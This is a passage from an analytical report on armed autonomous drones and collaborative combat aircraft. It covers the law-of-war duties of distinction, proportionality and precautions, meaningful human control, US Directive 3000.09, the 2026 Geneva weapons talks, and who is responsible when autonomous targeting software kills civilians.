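Ukrainian FPV pilots usually fight very close to the front, and Watling found that most FPV kills happened within 3 kilometres either side of Ukraine's forward positions. The pilot sits still, watches one target through the drone's camera and can often steer away until the last second. A CCA's pilot may be flying a fighter at the same time, and an AIM-120 missile can hit an aircraft many kilometres away that she never sees. The freedom that works for an FPV crew is therefore riskier with a CCA, even when both use similar software.

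The difference in numbers affects how quickly an air force can learn. Ukraine uses more drones in a day than the total number of CCAs the US Air Force plans to buy. If a new guidance program fails on 100 FPVs, the army loses perhaps $40,000 and learns something by the end of the day. No air force can afford to learn about CCAs that way, so it will depend much more on simulations and test ranges, which don't fully reproduce an enemy's jamming and decoys.

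Some lessons transfer. Shared maps help a crew find targets whatever it flies, and large aircraft will also need software that can finish an attack when the link fails. Ukraine's coordination problems could be worse with CCAs, because a corps commander who cannot get an FPV unit's help has other weapons, while a fighter pilot whose CCAs are under someone else's command may have no other protection from an enemy missile. Ukraine's longer-range drones are a better comparison than FPVs, but there is less public evidence about them.

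The Minab strike is relevant to any aircraft that attacks coordinates supplied by somebody else, including a large uncrewed aircraft, which can carry weapons powerful enough to destroy a building. The person who approves its attack should see how old the evidence is and who last checked what the building was for.

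## What do the rules require, and who is responsible?

The planners of the Minab strike relied on an old record of what the building was. Their position under the law of war depends partly on whether they did enough to check that record. No separate treaty covers uncrewed aircraft or military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds that the existing law applies to every weapon, including those that use AI. Any attack must therefore respect the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

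### Three duties in an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties in the most detail. Britain and Australia have ratified it. The United States has not, but accepts that it is bound by the basic duties.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A missile launcher is a military objective by nature. A bus becomes one by use while it carries soldiers, and stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses this example to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, because a bus's use may change before the weapon strikes.

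Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is hard to judge when a commander authorises attacks across a whole area. Suppose she lets drones attack any missile launcher in a zone for an hour, and her staff expect to find 12. Eleven are in empty fields and one is beside a clinic, where an attack would probably kill 36 people. The average is three deaths per launcher, which she might accept. But if each strike counts as a separate attack, the strike beside the clinic may be unlawful whatever the average. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it would weigh the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts. This probably would not allow an hour of separate strikes to count as one attack. The commander can avoid the problem by excluding the clinic's surroundings from the zone.

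The duty of precautions is the most specific about who must act. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so a planner with a week must do more than a pilot with eight seconds. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop.

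Britain also declared that the duty to stop an attack falls only on people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. This is reasonable, since nobody can cancel an attack through a dead radio link. But it means that an operator who loses contact with a drone no longer has that duty, and compliance with the law then depends on the planner's precautions.

### What counts as meaningful human control?

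These duties apply to people, so people need enough control over a weapon to carry them out. Campaigners and many governments call this "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. There are several accounts of what makes control meaningful.

A 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre concentrates on the people using the weapon, who must make an informed and conscious decision to use it and know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must also have designed and tested the weapon properly, and its users must have had the right training.

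The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different pair of conditions in 2018, neither of which requires anyone to be watching at the moment of attack. Under the first, tracking, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who designed and deployed it. Under the second, tracing, at least one person must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

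The earlier case of the damaged friendly fighter shows how the accounts differ. The fighter met all of the commander's careful conditions for firing, although smoke was pouring from it. If CCAs had fired on it under those conditions, the commander's decision might still pass the 2015 test, because she was trained and well informed when she made it. But it would fail the tracking condition, because the smoke was a reason to hold fire and the software could not respond to it. Tracking is therefore very demanding, and a CCA could meet it for a narrow task such as stopping missiles, but probably not for a general search.

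The ICRC looks more at how people use the weapon. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening these constraints. Limits on targets, time and place are easier to check than an operator's state of mind, though a weapon can stay within them all and still hit the wrong vehicle.

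Critics object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says neither that phrase nor the American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has an agreed definition. Governments disagree even about when people must exercise control. One question at the UN weapons talks in 2025 was whether people can exercise it before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

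A vague standard can still be useful. Commanders already apply "feasible" and "excessive", which are no more precise than "meaningful". "Meaningful" can rule out clear cases, such as an operator who has ten seconds to approve each attack and sees only the machine's own classification. The word is much less useful to an engineer, who needs to know how long the operator must have and what should be on her screen. A commander can supply those details for each mission, as with the expiry times and zones described earlier, but a treaty that left every detail to commanders would add little to existing law.

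### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States uses the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgement over the use of force. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, American diplomats described the standard as deliberately flexible, because the right level changes with the weapon and its surroundings.

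This policy does not always require a human in the loop, although people often claim it does. The directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved, and such a weapon by definition needs no further human input once activated. A person has to exercise judgement, but may do so when choosing the area, the targets and the time. Individual programmes can be stricter, as in the tests where CCA software had to request permission for every simulated shot.

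The directive regulates autonomous weapons mainly through a review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows human judgement, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. For the second approval, testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

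Several uses are exempt, so one CCA can fall under different rules depending on its task.

| What the CCA does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks one fighter that the lead pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Intercepts missiles fired at a crewed tanker, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not, because it is local defence of a crewed aircraft |
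| Intercepts missiles fired at another CCA, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Searches a zone for any fighter of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before service |

An aircraft designed for all four tasks needs the review because of the fourth. Another exemption covers non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment. The two exemptions for defence apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning military equipment. A missile clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter does, because the directive leaves the definition to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

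A change of setting can also move the same hardware into a different category. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. That makes the drones semi-autonomous in use, although their software could do more.

A local commander may not change what a weapon is approved to do on her own initiative. The directive makes the combatant commanders, who run operations in each region, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon beyond its approval. Under mission command, a wing commander who has lost contact with headquarters can choose new targets for her CCAs, but she cannot switch them into an autonomous attack mode that the senior officials never approved, even if doing so would serve her commander's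 intent.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The requirement for human judgement, the testing rules and the law of war still apply, but the waiver removes the main occasion on which officials outside the programme ask whether it has met them.

The directive contains a procedure for approving offensive fully autonomous weapons and does not ban them. Just Security therefore goes too far in its "natural reading" that the US military does not currently authorise any. Just Security also notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it has none in use.

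### A revision three months late

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, is meant to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and war. Its deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon has finished the revision or loosened the senior review. The Pentagon may have adopted a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

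In a letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego asked the defence secretary six questions and set a two-week deadline for answers (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). His main fear was that hastily fielded weapons would kill American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host American forces. He also warned that an enemy could deceive a drone into attacking a host country's civilians, so that its government would close its bases and airspace to the United States. Such a closure could be more valuable to the enemy than destroying the drone, but the directive's critics seldom mention this danger.

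Two of Gallego's questions covered both weapons and software that recommends targets. The directive applies only to weapons, so a program that only compiles a target list can fall outside it. At Minab, people chose the coordinates and the Maven software did not fire any weapons, so a stricter rule for autonomous weapons would probably not have changed that attack. Gallego also asked which staff were working on civilian harm, a fair question after the cuts to US Central Command's team.

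The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can loosen it without a vote in Congress. A statute requiring a person to approve each attack would be harder to change, but it would have to account for missile defence, where approving every shot separately may be impossible.

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 guides how staffs find, choose and attack targets, while the directive governs which weapons the Pentagon may develop and put into service. The passages that Bloomberg reported, on AI starting actions and on completely autonomous systems, indicate what planners expect in future, but they do not exempt any weapon from senior review. If the revised directive speeds up the review or widens the exemptions, those expectations will be much easier to meet.

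### Would the new command fight?

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a four-star officer will lead it, and it will build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military. By that description, the command equips forces for other commanders to use.

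Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's approved mission from a memo of 30 November. Most of it is about working with industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems, but it also includes the phrase "deliver persistent combat power", which could mean supplying drones to regional commanders or sending out units that fight. The command is to receive "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy to buy equipment and manage careers. These powers would not rule out a combat role, since US Special Operations Command already has them and can also direct some operations.

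On the published evidence, the new command would mainly equip forces. If so, the existing regional commanders would still decide on attacks and remain responsible for those decisions. The new command would influence attacks through the software it bought, the default settings it accepted and the training it gave.

These duties may conflict with the new command's purpose. Under the 2023 directive, the heads of the services and of Special Operations Command must certify that operators have the training to exercise human judgement. The directive predates the new command and doesn't mention it. If the revised directive gives this task to the head of the new command, that officer will be under orders to deliver drones quickly but will have to withhold them when crews are not ready.

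The memo sets targets of 7 January 2027 for a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. Creating such a command needs legislation. Vincent reports that officials also planned to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Hegseth could therefore start much of the work without legislation, but he would need it to create a full combatant command.

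### Britain and the talks in Geneva

In a 2022 policy, Britain's Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. This may be stricter than the American position, depending on what counts as "fully" autonomous. If setting the limits beforehand is enough human involvement, both governments may accept a drone that searches a small zone for a radar.

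Britain wants to develop international rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which governments restrict particular weapons. According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the British delegate called the convention "uniquely suited" to the subject. The delegate asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not commit Britain to a binding treaty. Austria asked for treaty negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how people should control these weapons.

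All of them were responding to a report that government experts had adopted by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It sets out possible elements of an agreement, including human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. The wording had changed a good deal during the talks. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have told states not to make or transfer lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but let them keep a few for training and developing countermeasures. By August the ICRC was objecting that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and did not ban weapons designed to attack people. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through major changes at the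 last minute.

The review conference met in Geneva in November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold supports a treaty and was reporting on closed meetings,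 but the conference president, Julien Thöni, also said that some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

The agreed mandate gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible. The mandate is better than another round of general discussion because the experts now have to produce something. But the countries that prevented negotiations can also prevent a binding result in 2028. The 163 states that backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October could write a treaty elsewhere, where no single state would have a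 veto. That treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

The Geneva outcome does not change an air commander's obligations today. She must still apply the three duties, her country's policy and her rules of engagement.

### One strike and five possible answers

Responsibility for an attack is easier to see in an invented example. An air commander authorises a wing commander to send armed CCAs to attack missile launchers in a valley between 13:00 and 14:00, provided no civilian traffic is using the road. At 12:50 a reconnaissance crew reports buses there. The wing commander reads the report and launches anyway. At 13:20 the operator sees a bus on his screen, but he is dealing with another aircraft. Half a minute later the software classifies the bus as a launcher, and the CCA destroys it, killing 30 civilians. The developer knew from tests that its software sometimes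 made this mistake with long vehicles seen from behind, but left the problem out of the manual.

| Who | Part in the strike | Facts that point to responsibility | Facts that would excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air commander | Set the zone, hours and condition | He knew, or should have known, that the wing ignored such conditions | He had good reason to expect the wing to obey |
| Wing commander | Launched after the report of buses | She read the report and went ahead | The report never reached her |
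| Operator | Did not stop the attack | He recognised the bus and had time and a working link | The link had failed, or he had too many aircraft to watch |
| Developer | Concealed a known fault | It knew that users would rely on the software near civilians | It disclosed the fault and the air force accepted it |
| State | Its armed forces made the attack | Its forces broke the law | None that depends on which person was at fault |

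The wing commander is in the worst position because she broke the condition attached to her authority. Whether she committed a war crime could depend on the court. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof of intent and knowledge, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. An American court martial could also convict her of dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough, but that charge would treat 30 deaths as a failure to do her job properly.

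The air commander remained responsible after delegating the authority. Under command responsibility, a commander is liable for crimes by subordinates under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. One disobedient launch may not show that he failed. If the wing had already launched into civilian traffic twice that week and he had left its authority in place, he would have little defence.

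Whether the operator is to blame depends largely on his workload. If he was supervising one aircraft and had half a minute to act, he should have stopped the attack. If he was supervising 12, he may never have had a real chance to stop it, and investigators should ask who assigned him so many. Blaming him simply because he was the last person who could have intervened would protect the people who made intervention impractical.

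Courts have few ways to hold the developer liable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The victims' families sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, largely because the case arose from combat. A contractor that hid a known fault from the air force could still face a government claim or prosecution for fraud, but neither would entitle the bus passengers' families to compensation.

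### Is there a responsibility gap?

In the bus case there are, if anything, too many people to blame, whereas the claimed responsibility gap arises when nobody seems to deserve blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004, writing about learning machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, he argued, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for behaviour neither could predict, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

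We can test this by changing the facts of the valley strike. Suppose there was no report of buses, the developer disclosed an error rate of one in 1,000, everyone obeyed the conditions, and jamming cut the operator's link before the bus appeared. The software still attacks the bus, killing thirty civilians. The strike may now have broken no law, leaving no one for a court to convict, because the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them and allows for honest mistakes.

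The mistake was partly predictable, however. If the air force's CCAs examine 5,000 civilian vehicles in a month and mistake one in 1,000 for a launcher, they will make five such mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The commander could have known that the software would probably attack a civilian vehicle, even though he could not have known it would be this bus. He and the officials who approved the weapon are answerable for accepting that error rate. Whether the rate was acceptable depends on what the attacks achieved and whether a tighter zone or a second look would have prevented the mistakes.

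Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. It does not cover a drone's actions, because a drone has no intentions that a court could judge and so cannot commit a crime. The rule can make an air commander liable for a wing commander's crimes, and a wing commander liable for an operator's. To hold any of them liable for what the drone did, a court would have to look at their own decisions to launch it or leave it in use. Liability is easier to establish after the first mistake, because a commander who sends the same software back to the same road the next day, with the same settings, has been warned that it can fail there.

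Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones search the area for individual vehicles. If they then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible, because he approved an attack on a particular formation and no person judged the separate vehicles. He could have prevented the doubt by deciding before launch whether his approval covered tanks that left the formation. If he knew that the drones would keep searching and said nothing, the better view is that he chose to let them.

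State responsibility covers more than individual criminal responsibility, because a state owes reparation for its armed forces' breaches of the law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it only partly answers Sparrow's concern, because reparation does not punish anyone. State responsibility also does not apply when a strike was an honest mistake that broke no law, although the state can still choose to compensate the victims' families.

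It also depends heavily on governments' willingness to cooperate. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab. People chose that target, so this gap in accountability has little to do with software.

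Autonomy can still make it harder in practice to establish who is responsible. When a pilot bombs a bus, there is one obvious person to question. With a CCA, the relevant decisions may include a threshold that an engineer chose two years earlier, a zone that a planner drew that morning and a software update that nobody mentioned to the operator. Each person can honestly say that someone else made the decision that mattered. An air force can reduce this problem by naming the officer who accepts each setting and keeping a record of what the drone detected, who gave it permission and when its link failed. The 2023 directive requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit, but this requirement doesn't give a victim's family or a foreign court the right to see the record.
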